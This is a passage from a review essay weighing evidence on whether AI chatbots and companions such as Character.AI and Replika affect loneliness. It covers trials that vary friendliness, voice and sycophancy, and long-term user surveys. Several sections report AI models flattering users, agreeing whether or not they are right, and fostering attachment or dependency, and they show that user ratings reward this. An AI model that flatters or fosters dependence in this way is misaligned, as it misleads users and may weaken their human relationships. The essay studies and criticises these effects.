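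The trials also recruited different people. New students live among others who want to make friends, and most of those in the trial by Li and colleagues were not severely lonely. According to UBC's account, AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. The evidence on older adults is too weak to settle this. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomized trials with 190 participants and found an average effect on loneliness of −0.67. The interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23, so the agents could have greatly reduced loneliness or greatly increased it.

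De Freitas also found larger benefits among lonelier people, according to Sasin. Lonelier people may have more to gain, and this pattern would help explain the result in the Chinese trial. But people who score unusually high on loneliness at one moment tend to score closer to their usual level soon afterwards, whatever they do in between. A fair test would compare the loneliest chatbot users with equally lonely people in another group. People who choose a companion app may differ from all these participants, and studies that follow such users over months must do without random assignment.

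Finally, participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. They knew whether they had just spent 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot. In the week-long study, De Freitas and colleagues asked another 246 people to imagine the daily chats and predict how lonely they would feel before and after each one. They predicted a drop of 4.4 points, about three-quarters of the actual 5.9-point drop, without talking to Jessie. Some of the participants who did chat may therefore have reported what they expected to feel. This is probably not the whole explanation, because in the earlier single-session experiment people felt less lonely after chatting than they had predicted.

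Demand effects should have made chatbots look better in the longer trials too, unless participants disliked AI or expected it to fail, so the lack of any clear benefit in those trials is a little more convincing. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, demand effects could instead have favored giving up AI, because many people believe that a break from technology is good for them. Zhao and colleagues had the comparison group abstain for a day partly to reduce this problem. Participants who wanted to say the break had helped would probably also have said they felt happier, but the trial found no significant improvement in their emotional state or general well-being.

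## Experiments that vary how the AI behaves

Comparing a chatbot with a journal or a fellow student helps show how much to expect of it. To learn how developers should build one, researchers need to give every participant an AI and randomly assign how it behaves. Since 2025, several large trials have varied whether the AI types or speaks, how hard it tries to befriend people and how readily it agrees with them. People usually preferred the warmer and more agreeable versions. There is little evidence that these versions helped their social lives more, and one trial found that an agreeable AI left people slightly less satisfied with human company.

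### Voice, text and time spent

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Participants were randomly assigned to nine groups of about 109 people, one for each combination of three modes and three kinds of conversation. They either typed, talked to a formal and efficient voice, or talked to an engaging voice that expressed feelings and reflected the user's own. Some could choose any subject, some got personal prompts, such as what they were most grateful for, and others got impersonal ones, such as how history had shaped modern technology.

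In the main analysis, people who used either voice ended up less lonely than those who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People with personal prompts ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics. Each difference would be less than one point on the 20-to-80 scale.

Even these small differences are doubtful. The analysis adjusted for how long people chatted, but the mode itself affected chat time, which averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. The adjustment therefore compares unusually keen people who typed for six minutes a day with typical users of the engaging voice, which undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. The published figures also suggest that the analysis treated nearly 5,000 weekly questionnaires as if each came from a different person, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are.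 Fang and colleagues report another analysis that allows for repeated answers from the same person, in which neither the mode nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with family and friends, or dependence on the chatbot.

The trial's better-known result is that people who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier and had less contact with others. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. People chose how long to chat beyond the daily task, so the result doesn't establish that heavy use made them lonelier, though it is often reported that way. Suppose a man's relationship ends in the second week, and he becomes lonelier and starts talking to ChatGPT for twenty minutes a night. He would contribute to the correlation even if the chats did him no harm. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that would not account for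 a break-up that came later.

The correlation is also weak. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use was associated with a loneliness score 0.03 points higher on the 1-to-4 scale, or about 0.7 points on the 20-to-80 scale. People randomly assigned to the engaging voice chatted about 40% longer than those assigned to text, and were not detectably lonelier. But the difference was less than two minutes a day, so it is little evidence of whether chatting for hours causes loneliness. A trial that randomly assigned people to chat for five minutes or an hour a day would be much more informative.

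Loneliness fell slightly across the groups over the four weeks. No group went without ChatGPT, so the drop could have come from ordinary recovery or the time of year.

The trial also provides weak evidence that passing reminders from a companion AI are not enough to improve people's social lives. Fang and colleagues had a language model classify ChatGPT's messages. In text conversations, about 15% of the messages suggested social activities and 23% reminded users of the value of human connection. Both were less common in the voice modes, yet participants who typed did not have more contact with other people than those who used voice. The evidence is weak because the modes differed in other ways too, and most participants were only moderately lonely.

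### Turning friendliness up and down

Kirk and colleagues varied an AI's friendliness in small, even steps using a steering vector. A language model processes a conversation as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is a set of numbers added to them to change how the model behaves. The researchers derived theirs from about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one friendly and one businesslike version. Adding the vector made the model joke more, describe feelings and experiences of its own, and show more personal interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model colder and more formal.

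Written instructions would have been simpler than a steering vector, but users can override them. In simulated conversations, a user asked the AI partway through to change its style, for example to talk like a close friend. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking behaviour, while the model with the steering vector shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

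The researchers used five settings, in which they subtracted the whole vector, subtracted half of it, left the model unchanged, added half, or added all of it. In the four-week trial, 2,028 British adults had conversations lasting five to ten minutes each. In a second trial, another 1,506 British adults had a single conversation and answered questions again about a month later.

People found the moderate setting, with half the vector added, the most engaging. They also became most attached to this version and were most likely to see it as a friend, and it made them most eager to seek AI companionship in future. The friendliest setting scored lower on all of these measures, perhaps because people find it off-putting when a machine claims to have lived through things.

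Many ordinary products are already close to the peak. When Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the typical 2025 model was about as friendly as their model with a little over a quarter of the vector added. Friendliness had been rising by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. If people respond to other models as they did to this one, they would like a typical assistant more and grow more attached to it if it were made slightly friendlier.

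After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions a little less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. Their ratings of the AI's helpfulness hardly changed.

As the vector made the model friendlier, it also made the model agree with users more, whether or not they were right. The model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89% across a range of settings slightly wider than the one used in the trials. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

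Giving the AI a memory made less difference than changing its manner. Kirk and colleagues gave half the participants a model that could draw on summaries of their earlier conversations. These participants saw the AI as slightly more like a friend, by 3 points out of 100, compared with 14 points for relationship-seeking behaviour. But memory did not make the AI more likeable or improve participants' social or emotional health. Among versions without a memory, friendly ones seemed more personalised than cold ones.

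*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a trial at Google DeepMind. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationship advice with an AI on five consecutive days. Depending on the condition, the AI had access to earlier conversations, the person's answers to a long questionnaire, or no information about them. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated conversations than on what information it had, though memory may matter more over a year than over five days. In an early test, the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent this, a safeguard that commercial companions may lack.

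### Attachment without better social health

At the end of each week, Kirk and colleagues asked people how sad they felt that their conversations were over. Sadness was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it was probably a response to the study ending.

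At the end, participants could leave at once or spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. They were paid a fixed wage and earned nothing extra for staying, but 44% still said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among people who had talked to the AI only once. However, participants did not say goodbye significantly more often to the friendly versions than to the cold ones.

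People who discussed personal and emotional subjects also became more interested in future AI companionship than those who debated policy, by 7.5 points. The difference between the friendly and cold versions was 5.8 points. So even if a developer makes a general assistant quite formal, people who confide in it could still want more of its company.

Little of this attachment was severe. Fang and colleagues asked about much stronger feelings, such as "an unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot seemed distant. After a week of use, participants averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

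Growing attachment to the AI isn't necessarily a bad sign. Kirk and colleagues point out that in a good human relationship, too, the early excitement fades while the bond deepens. But people in a good relationship usually feel better understood over time, whereas these participants felt less understood by the AI each week, especially with the friendlier versions.

The attachment also brought no detectable improvement in social health, a measure that combined loneliness with contact with family and friends. After four weeks, the difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10, which makes both a benefit large enough to matter and much harm unlikely. At five to ten minutes a day, a friendly manner didn't seem to displace people's relationships, as it might have if AI company reduced their desire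 to see others. But everyone in this comparison talked to an AI, so it can't show whether doing so was better or worse than not.

After four weeks, people who had personal conversations with the AI had slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy with it, by 0.06 standard deviations. People who debated policy for the month had better emotional health than people in a separate trial who had talked to the AI only once, while those who discussed personal matters were about the same as that group. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal conversations failed to provide a benefit rather than caused harm. However, participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so this comparison is less certain than the one within the four-week trial.

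### One extra person in 23

Averages can hide a minority who respond badly. To look for one, Kirk and colleagues calculated two trends for each person over the four weeks: whether they liked the AI more or less, and whether they felt more or less sad when each week's conversations ended. This sorts people into four groups:

| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
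| Sadder at the end of each week | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Less sad at the end of each week | 13.8% | 18.1% |

It is worrying when people like the AI less but grow sadder to leave it, much as people with addictions can keep wanting a drug they no longer enjoy. Kirk and colleagues call this combination a dependency pattern, and they estimate that one additional person develops it for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

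Working back from the published figures, about 25 in every 100 people showed the pattern with the friendly versions and about 21 in every 100 with the cold ones. Before rounding, the difference is about 4.3 people per 100, or one extra person in 23, so the figure doesn't mean that one user in 23 becomes dependent. When the researchers compared people who discussed personal subjects with a friendly AI to people who debated policy with a cold one, the difference was one extra person in 11. That comparison is closer to the way people use companions.

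The estimate is imprecise. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that the true figure for friendliness alone could range from about one extra person in 12 to almost none. The definition is also loose, because it counts only the direction of each trend, not its size. Someone whose liking falls by a point and whose sadness rises by a point is grouped with someone who is bored with the AI but dreads losing it. This pattern is better described as an early warning, not as addiction, and it deserves a longer trial with questions about whether people have tried and failed to cut down.

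### An AI that takes the user's side

Friendliness and agreement increased together in that experiment, so a separate test of agreement is useful. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in total. The AI was meant to use the same tone with everyone and differ only in how it responded to their opinions. The sycophantic version affirmed people's views and reasoning, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because language models tend to agree with users by default, the researchers added a second step to remove any approving language from the neutral version's replies.

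When 228 participants rated the support they would want with a personal problem, they valued care and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from either. Among 391 others who discussed a problem with an AI, those who used a sycophantic version felt they had received more care and reassurance than those who used a neutral one, but they did not feel better informed. An agreeable AI can evidently provide, at least in the moment, the kind of support that people usually seek from friends and family.

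This could leave them with less reason to talk to those friends. In another study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions and then imagined discussing it with someone they would normally confide in. People who had used the sycophantic version expected it to take more effort to make that person understand (d = 0.18, where d is a standardized mean difference). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

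Both effects are small. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the sycophantic group expected more effort than about 57% of the neutral group and felt more talked out than about 60%. This is some of the most direct evidence for the dulled-motive prediction, but nobody checked whether people then called their friend. There was also no comparison with human conversation. Someone who has spent an hour on the phone with her sister may also feel that she has said enough, and we wouldn't usually consider that harmful.

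The longest of the studies lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those who used an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as relationships and everyday habits. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version (d = 0.20). They spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, so the sycophantic AI seems to have lowered their satisfaction without reducing their social contact. A simple count of social contacts would miss this effect.

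Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI raised people's standards. A friend who gets tired or disagrees may seem disappointing after an AI that does neither. With the neutral version, people felt on average 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. With the sycophantic version, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers varied only the AI's behaviour, not the gap. Someone having a bad month with friends might have reported both a smaller gap and lower satisfaction.

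There are other reasons for caution. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, meaning it was planned but was not one of the main tests. The two groups did not differ significantly on a main measure, how well people felt understood by other humans. The discussion topics also centred on questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical agreement is most likely to do damage. The comparison was with a neutral AI, so it can't show that people would have been more satisfied without any AI.

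The results also conflict with those of Kirk and colleagues on one point. Their participants felt less understood by the AI over time, while people in the three-week study felt more understood, particularly by the sycophantic version, even though the AI remembered nothing between conversations. The difference may be due to the studies using different models, or to half of Kirk's participants debating policy. People may also tire of jokes and invented feelings sooner than they tire of being told they are right.

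The evidence doesn't show that lonely people are affected more than others. Ibrahim and colleagues found no larger effects on their main measures among people with weaker social ties. The study could have missed a difference, though, because those measures did not include satisfaction with social life, and detecting a difference between groups takes many more people than detecting an overall effect.

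### Whether agreement confirms lonely beliefs

The confirmation prediction was that an AI that agrees with lonely users might make them more certain that other people dislike them. None of these trials measured whether people came to expect more rejection, but some experiments on arguments measured something close to this.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. After eight rounds, those with a sycophantic version felt more in the right than those with a non-sycophantic one, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did. When the researchers gave 11 such models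 2,000 stories in which an online community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, however, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The choice of comparison may explain why the results differ. Ibrahim and colleagues compared agreement with neutrality, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with an AI designed not to endorse what people had done. In a related experiment with written replies, Cheng and colleagues used an alternative that said the person was at fault. Some of the effect they found could therefore come from the benefit of being challenged rather than the harm of agreement. If so, removing flattery wouldn't be enough, and designers would also need to have the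 AI raise the other side of the story.

Even a clear result about arguments might not apply to loneliness. People in an argument usually want to hear that they are right, but the woman whose colleagues went to lunch without her doesn't want to be right that they dislike her. A sycophantic AI might agree that they are cold, or it might assure her that everyone must love her. Cheng and colleagues note that an AI can contradict a person's words and still be sycophantic. For instance, it might tell someone who says "I think I did something wrong" that they did not. Such reassurance might comfort the woman, but it would give her no better evidence about her colleagues than agreement would.

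A better reason for concern is that the sycophantic replies Cheng and colleagues studied mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. A lonely person who has misread a situation needs help considering the other person's point of view, and an AI could fail to provide it even without criticizing anyone.

Testing this directly would not be hard. Researchers could recruit lonely people who have recently had an ambiguous experience, such as a friend not answering a text, and randomly assign them to discuss it with an AI that affirms their interpretation, one that stays neutral, or one that asks what else could explain the silence. Before and after the conversation, participants would estimate how likely it is that the friend has tired of them. A week later, the researchers would ask whether participants had contacted the friend and what had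 happened, because some of them will have been right about the friend.

### What user ratings reward

Developers train chatbots partly by having people compare or score replies, then making the kinds of reply they prefer more likely. These judgments usually come from brief exchanges, which in these trials favoured the versions that had no measurable social benefit for people.

In the last of the five studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled versions of the AI, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.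 These people had not been in the three-week study and exchanged only three messages with each version, so the result doesn't show that people stick with a sycophantic AI after it has made their friends seem less satisfying. But a developer who relied on a quick test like this one might give everyone the sycophantic version, even though 227 of the 500 participants preferred another one.

Cheng and colleagues found the same preference in ratings. People rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% higher, trusted that version more and were more willing to use it again, although it had made them less willing to make up after a quarrel.

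Collecting ratings later would help only in part. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendly versions' advantage was 4 points at the twentieth conversation, down from 11 earlier. Later ratings more accurately reflect what people enjoy in the long run, but the friendly versions would still score higher, even though they had no detectable benefit for social health.

Asking users whether the AI was helpful, rather than whether it was engaging, is not a complete solution either. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated friendly and cold versions as equally helpful, which fits the lack of any social benefit better than the engagement ratings do. But in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people consistently rated the sycophantic version as more helpful than the neutral one. People seem able to tell when a joke hasn't solved their problem, but have more trouble noticing that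 an answer was unhelpful when it agreed with what they already thought.

The harms in these trials were small, and an enjoyable conversation is worth something in itself. The ratings are a reasonable guide to which version people will enjoy, but they contain very little information about loneliness. A developer who wants to reduce loneliness therefore has to measure it, by randomly assigning users to different versions and asking them some weeks later about their loneliness and their contact with other people. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, a developer would need about 1,600 people for each version, which is more than any of these trials had in a single group but not many for a service with millions of users.

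## Long-term studies of people who use AI companions

In most of the trials, researchers chose the chatbot, told people to use it for a few minutes a day and stopped after a few weeks. Someone who has confided in the same AI character every night for a year may respond differently. Studies of people who chose to use AI companions themselves mostly find that those who want company from the AI are worse off than other users, and one found that people felt more isolated after their use increased. But unhappy people have more reason to seek company from an AI, which could explain much or possibly all of this pattern.

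### A year of surveys in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents said they had used chatbots socially in the past four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions, so many of these people may not have had a chatbot they would call a companion.

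The surveys measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection. On both measures, lonelier people tended to use chatbots more four months later. When people's use increased, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated at the next survey, but their social connection did not fall significantly.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says she expects any changes to be "relatively subtle" and to affect feelings of isolation before a person's more stable self-image. That is plausible, but answers to a single question also vary more by chance than scores on a longer scale. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make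 them lonelier.

### Comparing people with themselves

A simple comparison of users with non-users can't separate the effects of chatbots from the differences between the people who choose them. A within-person lagged model reduces this problem by comparing each person with herself. It takes her usual loneliness and her usual chatbot use, and then looks at how far she departs from them in each survey. In its simplest form, it has two equations:

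loneliness now = *a* × loneliness last time + *b* × chatbot use last time + everything else

chatbot use now = *c* × chatbot use last time + *d* × loneliness last time + everything else

Each quantity is a departure from the person's own average. If *b* is positive, people who used chatbots more than usual in April tended to be lonelier than usual in August, even after accounting for their loneliness in April. If *d* is positive, higher loneliness tended to precede higher use. Both can be positive, which would be a feedback loop.

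The method removes the influence of anything that stays constant all year, such as shyness or living alone, but not of things that change. Suppose a woman's depression starts to worsen in March. In April she talks to ChatGPT more because people tire her, and by August she feels cut off from everyone. Her isolation would appear in the model as an effect of using the chatbot, although the depression may have caused both the isolation and the chatbot use.

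Folk and Dunn tried to deal with this by asking about major events such as break-ups and house moves. These events did not lead to more chatbot use, so they are unlikely to explain the result. A slow decline in someone's health or friendships is harder to detect with a list of events.

Rough measurement can also distort the model's results. If the woman already felt more isolated in April but happened to tick her usual answer, her loneliness would seem to have risen only after she used the chatbot. And if loneliness prompts someone to open an app within minutes, and the chat comforts her a few minutes later, surveys four months apart will miss both effects.

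### Character.AI users who want company

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Participants were surveyed only once, but half had used the service for more than a year. Each person's well-being score was the average of six ratings from 1 to 7, covering life satisfaction, good moods, bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging.

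About 12% of participants said companionship was their main reason for using Character.AI. Their well-being was 0.48 points lower (interval 0.25 to 0.70) than that of people who used it as intensively but mainly for other reasons. That difference is about a third of a standard deviation, by a rough calculation from the published figures. The 51% of participants who described their chatbots with words such as "friend" or "partner" scored 0.32 points lower than the rest. Among the 237 who shared their chat histories, those with a higher proportion of companionship conversations also had lower well-being.

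The difference was greater among people who used the chatbots intensively or were more willing to confide in them. The published models imply these differences in well-being between people who came mainly for company and everyone else:

| | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.71 |
| Willingness to confide | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.66 |

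These figures depend on only about 130 people who named companionship as their main reason. When Zhang and colleagues instead classified users by how they described their chatbots, neither intensity nor confiding significantly changed the gap.

Reverse causation, in which low well-being leads to companionship use, could easily produce a gap of this size. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users are going through a difficult period and average 3.5 on the well-being scale, while the other 800 average 5.1. If 30% of the first group and 8% of the second use chatbots mainly for company, those 124 people would average 4.3 and everyone else 4.8, a gap of half a point, even if the chatbots had no effect on anyone. If the unhappiest people also talk and confide the most, the gap will also widen with heavier use and more confiding.

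The content of the chats makes this explanation more likely. In the shared chats, 61% of the most personal conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. Some users described childhood trauma that predated Character.AI. If people mostly open up to a chatbot when something is badly wrong, those who do so would feel worse on average even if the conversations helped a little. The correlation therefore doesn't show that opening up to a chatbot lacks the benefit that opening up to a friend usually has.

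More intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, by 0.27 points for each standard deviation of intensity. This isn't good evidence of a benefit either, because the intensity scale asked people whether they agreed with statements about being proud to use character chatbots and sorry to lose them, and cheerful people may agree more readily.

### Less time with people

If companions do make people lonelier, displacement is the most obvious way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked for displacement by surveying 1,182 Character.AI users and resurveying 439 of them after an average of 12 months. They recruited these users the same way as for the earlier survey, and the two groups probably overlap, so the newer study isn't fully independent evidence.

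By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the share who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 52% to 66%. People who had used Character.AI intensively at the start also used it more for company a year later, even after accounting for their original reasons for using it. So people can come to use a chatbot for companionship without having planned to, and a developer can't identify all its companion users by asking new customers what they want.

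To test whether AI companions displace human contact, Zhang and colleagues used mediation analysis, which breaks a correlation into steps. At the second survey, each standard deviation of more intensive use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less in-person time with people. Each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplying the two gives 0.02 standard deviations, the part of the lower well-being that the analysis attributes to reduced human contact.

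The difference in well-being linked to reduced human contact is very small, and by Zhang and colleagues' estimates it makes up only about a quarter of the association between more intensive use and lower well-being. After allowing for in-person time, more intensive use still went with well-being 0.06 standard deviations lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reduced contact mainly explains the link because this remainder was not statistically significant, but a non-significant result does not show that the remainder is zero.

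A bigger problem is that the order of events is unclear. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use and well-being. A man who lost touch with his friends, became unhappy and then turned to Character.AI would fit the model as well as one who neglected his friends for it. How people used chatbots in the first survey had no significant direct link to their well-being a year later, after the researchers adjusted for starting well-being and later chatbot use.

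Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Those who did return had been less happy at the start and had used Character.AI less intensively. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but no adjustment can establish what happened to the heavy users who did not return.

### Replika users before and after

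In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. They identified 3,451 users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. For comparison, they collected posts by people who discussed general chatbots, people who discussed voice assistants and people who did not post about AI assistants.

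The analysis subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among similar Replika users. For example, if mentions of loneliness rose from 10 to 14 per thousand posts among Replika users and from 10 to 11 in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be three additional mentions per thousand posts. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a pandemic winter.

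Replika users began writing more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. They also expressed more grief and wrote more about other people, so the changes don't all suggest withdrawal. Whatever led someone to try Replika, such as a bereavement, could have kept affecting their writing for months. The users had also just joined a forum where members discuss their loneliness openly, and may have become more willing to share feelings they already had.

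Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users, who described comfort and more confidence with people, but over-reliance and withdrawal too. Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* that the effects depend heavily on context.

### Users who seem to do well

*Self-Expansion Through AI* sorts 467 users into five groups by how they relate to their AI. It uses latent profile analysis, which groups people who give similar answers across several questions. The questions covered how useful and enriching people found the AI, how in tune with it they felt, how much they thought it could feel, and how much it had become part of their sense of self.

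| Group | Share of users | Loneliness (1–7) | Sense of closeness and care (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |

The people closest to their AI were the least lonely and found it the most useful. They were undecided about whether it could feel anything, so their attachment did not depend on believing that it had a mind.

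This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that close bonds with AI are generally bad for people, but the evidence for it is weak. The intimate-bonded group has only about 30 members, and its loneliness was not significantly lower than that of the two largest groups. Group membership explained 34% of the variation in how much closeness and care participants said they felt from talking to the AI, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. People who felt well cared for by a companion could therefore still be almost as lonely as other participants.

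The low loneliness of the intimate-bonded group is ambiguous too. Its members may have answered with their AI in mind, or they may have close friends and enjoy the AI as well, and we can't tell which from one survey. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, distinguished "Well-Adjusted Moderate" users from "Lonely Moderate" ones, which suggests that the amount of use alone is a poor guide to how someone is doing.

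### Do the isolated lose most?

Three researchers in Singapore, Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, think AI companions help some people and harm others. Their paper, described in SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), proposes a "rich-get-richer" pattern in which people with plenty of friends use a companion to rehearse a difficult conversation or to cope until a friend is free. It suggests that people without friends use a companion as a replacement, get less practice with humans and gradually lose their social skills. The paper offers a framework for existing evidence and reports no new experiment.

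This idea has a precedent in a 1998 study by Kraut and colleagues, which found small increases in loneliness and depression among new internet users. In 2002, they reported that these effects had largely faded in the same households. In a second sample, however, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. Kraut later worked on both Character.AI studies, so their data are a natural place to look for the same pattern.

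The argument depends on isolated people using companions differently, and the first Character.AI survey gives some support for this. For each standard deviation by which their social network was smaller, people were about three percentage points more likely to name companionship as their main reason for use. The argument is also that replacing people with AI is especially harmful to the isolated, but Zhang and colleagues found no support for this. The gap in well-being between companionship users and others was not significantly different for people with few close ties. They concluded that any difference was too small to matter, but the interval, from −0.14 to 0.28 points per standard deviation of network size, is wide enough to include a moderate one.

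The published model of this survey implies that a one-standard-deviation increase in intensity of use was associated with well-being 0.36 points higher among people with small networks and 0.14 points higher among those with large ones. Some accounts give the opposite impression, including Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), which says that intense use among people with smaller networks was associated with poor well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret the model's figures as a sign that human ties benefit heavy users less. The figures could equally mean that chatbots benefit people with few ties more, but neither interpretation is secure because use was not randomly assigned.

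Companion use could still widen the gap between connected and isolated people if it harms everyone and isolated people do more of it. On these figures, that effect would be tiny. Even if the whole association between companionship use and low well-being were causal, the extra use among people with small networks would lower their well-being by less than 0.02 points, while having a small network was itself associated with a difference of about half a point. However, this estimate leaves out any tendency of isolated people to start using Character.AI, because everyone in the survey already used it.

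The trials are also inconclusive. Lonelier people gained more from short chats in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, and Lu and Guo found a lasting benefit in severely lonely students, but Dunn says the effect on severely lonely people remains unknown. The Singapore group has identified a serious possibility, but designing a companion on the assumption that isolated users should use it less would be a mistake.

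### What users say

Many users are certain that companions help them. SmarterArticles describes a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month, 90% of whom were lonely. Thirty said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them thinking about suicide. They can't know what would have happened without it, but saving even a few lives would outweigh a small loss of average well-being.

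The supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), the journal version of the Character.AI survey, quotes users who describe both benefits and harms. One says that "talking to them does ease my loneliness", despite not feeling any real connection with the chatbots. Another reports getting better at awkward social situations. Others report staying up until two in the morning or no longer talking to a husband. One user says "it's taken care of some of my need to communicate with real people", which comes close to the prediction that AI companions dull the motive to seek human contact.

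Some of these accounts are more trustworthy than others. People can judge fairly well whether a conversation comforted them, and the short experiments also found that it often does. They are worse at judging whether it changed their relationships, as the three-week Replika trial suggested. People who blame a chatbot for their isolation may also be mistaken, since they may have withdrawn for other reasons. The supplement gives examples of each kind of answer but not how common each was, so it can't show whether benefit or harm was more common.

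### Separating the companion from the person

The main advantage of these studies is that they include the people developers and critics argue about. Participants in *Self-Expansion Through AI* spent an average of 5.5 hours a week with their companions, which they had created an average of 19 months earlier. By contrast, in the trial by Fang and colleagues, even people with the engaging voice averaged about 43 minutes a week. One Character.AI user recalled obsessively refreshing the page during outages, an attachment that a researcher could hardly produce by assigning someone a chatbot for a month.

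The longer and more freely people use an AI companion, the more their use reflects what else is happening in their lives. Asking better questions more often would help establish the order of events, but it wouldn't show how the same people would have felt without the AI. The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks addressed that problem, though few of them used it for company.

Researchers could run a similar trial with established companion users, randomly assigning volunteers to take a break now or in two months and offering human support to anyone who struggles. The most attached users might refuse, but outages could provide evidence about them, because outages affect users regardless of how happy they are. If heavy users contacted more friends during outages than on ordinary days, that would be good evidence that the companion displaces contact with friends. If they only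 felt lonelier, the companion was probably giving them something they couldn't quickly get elsewhere.

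## Trials of chatbots that teach coping skills or prompt human contact

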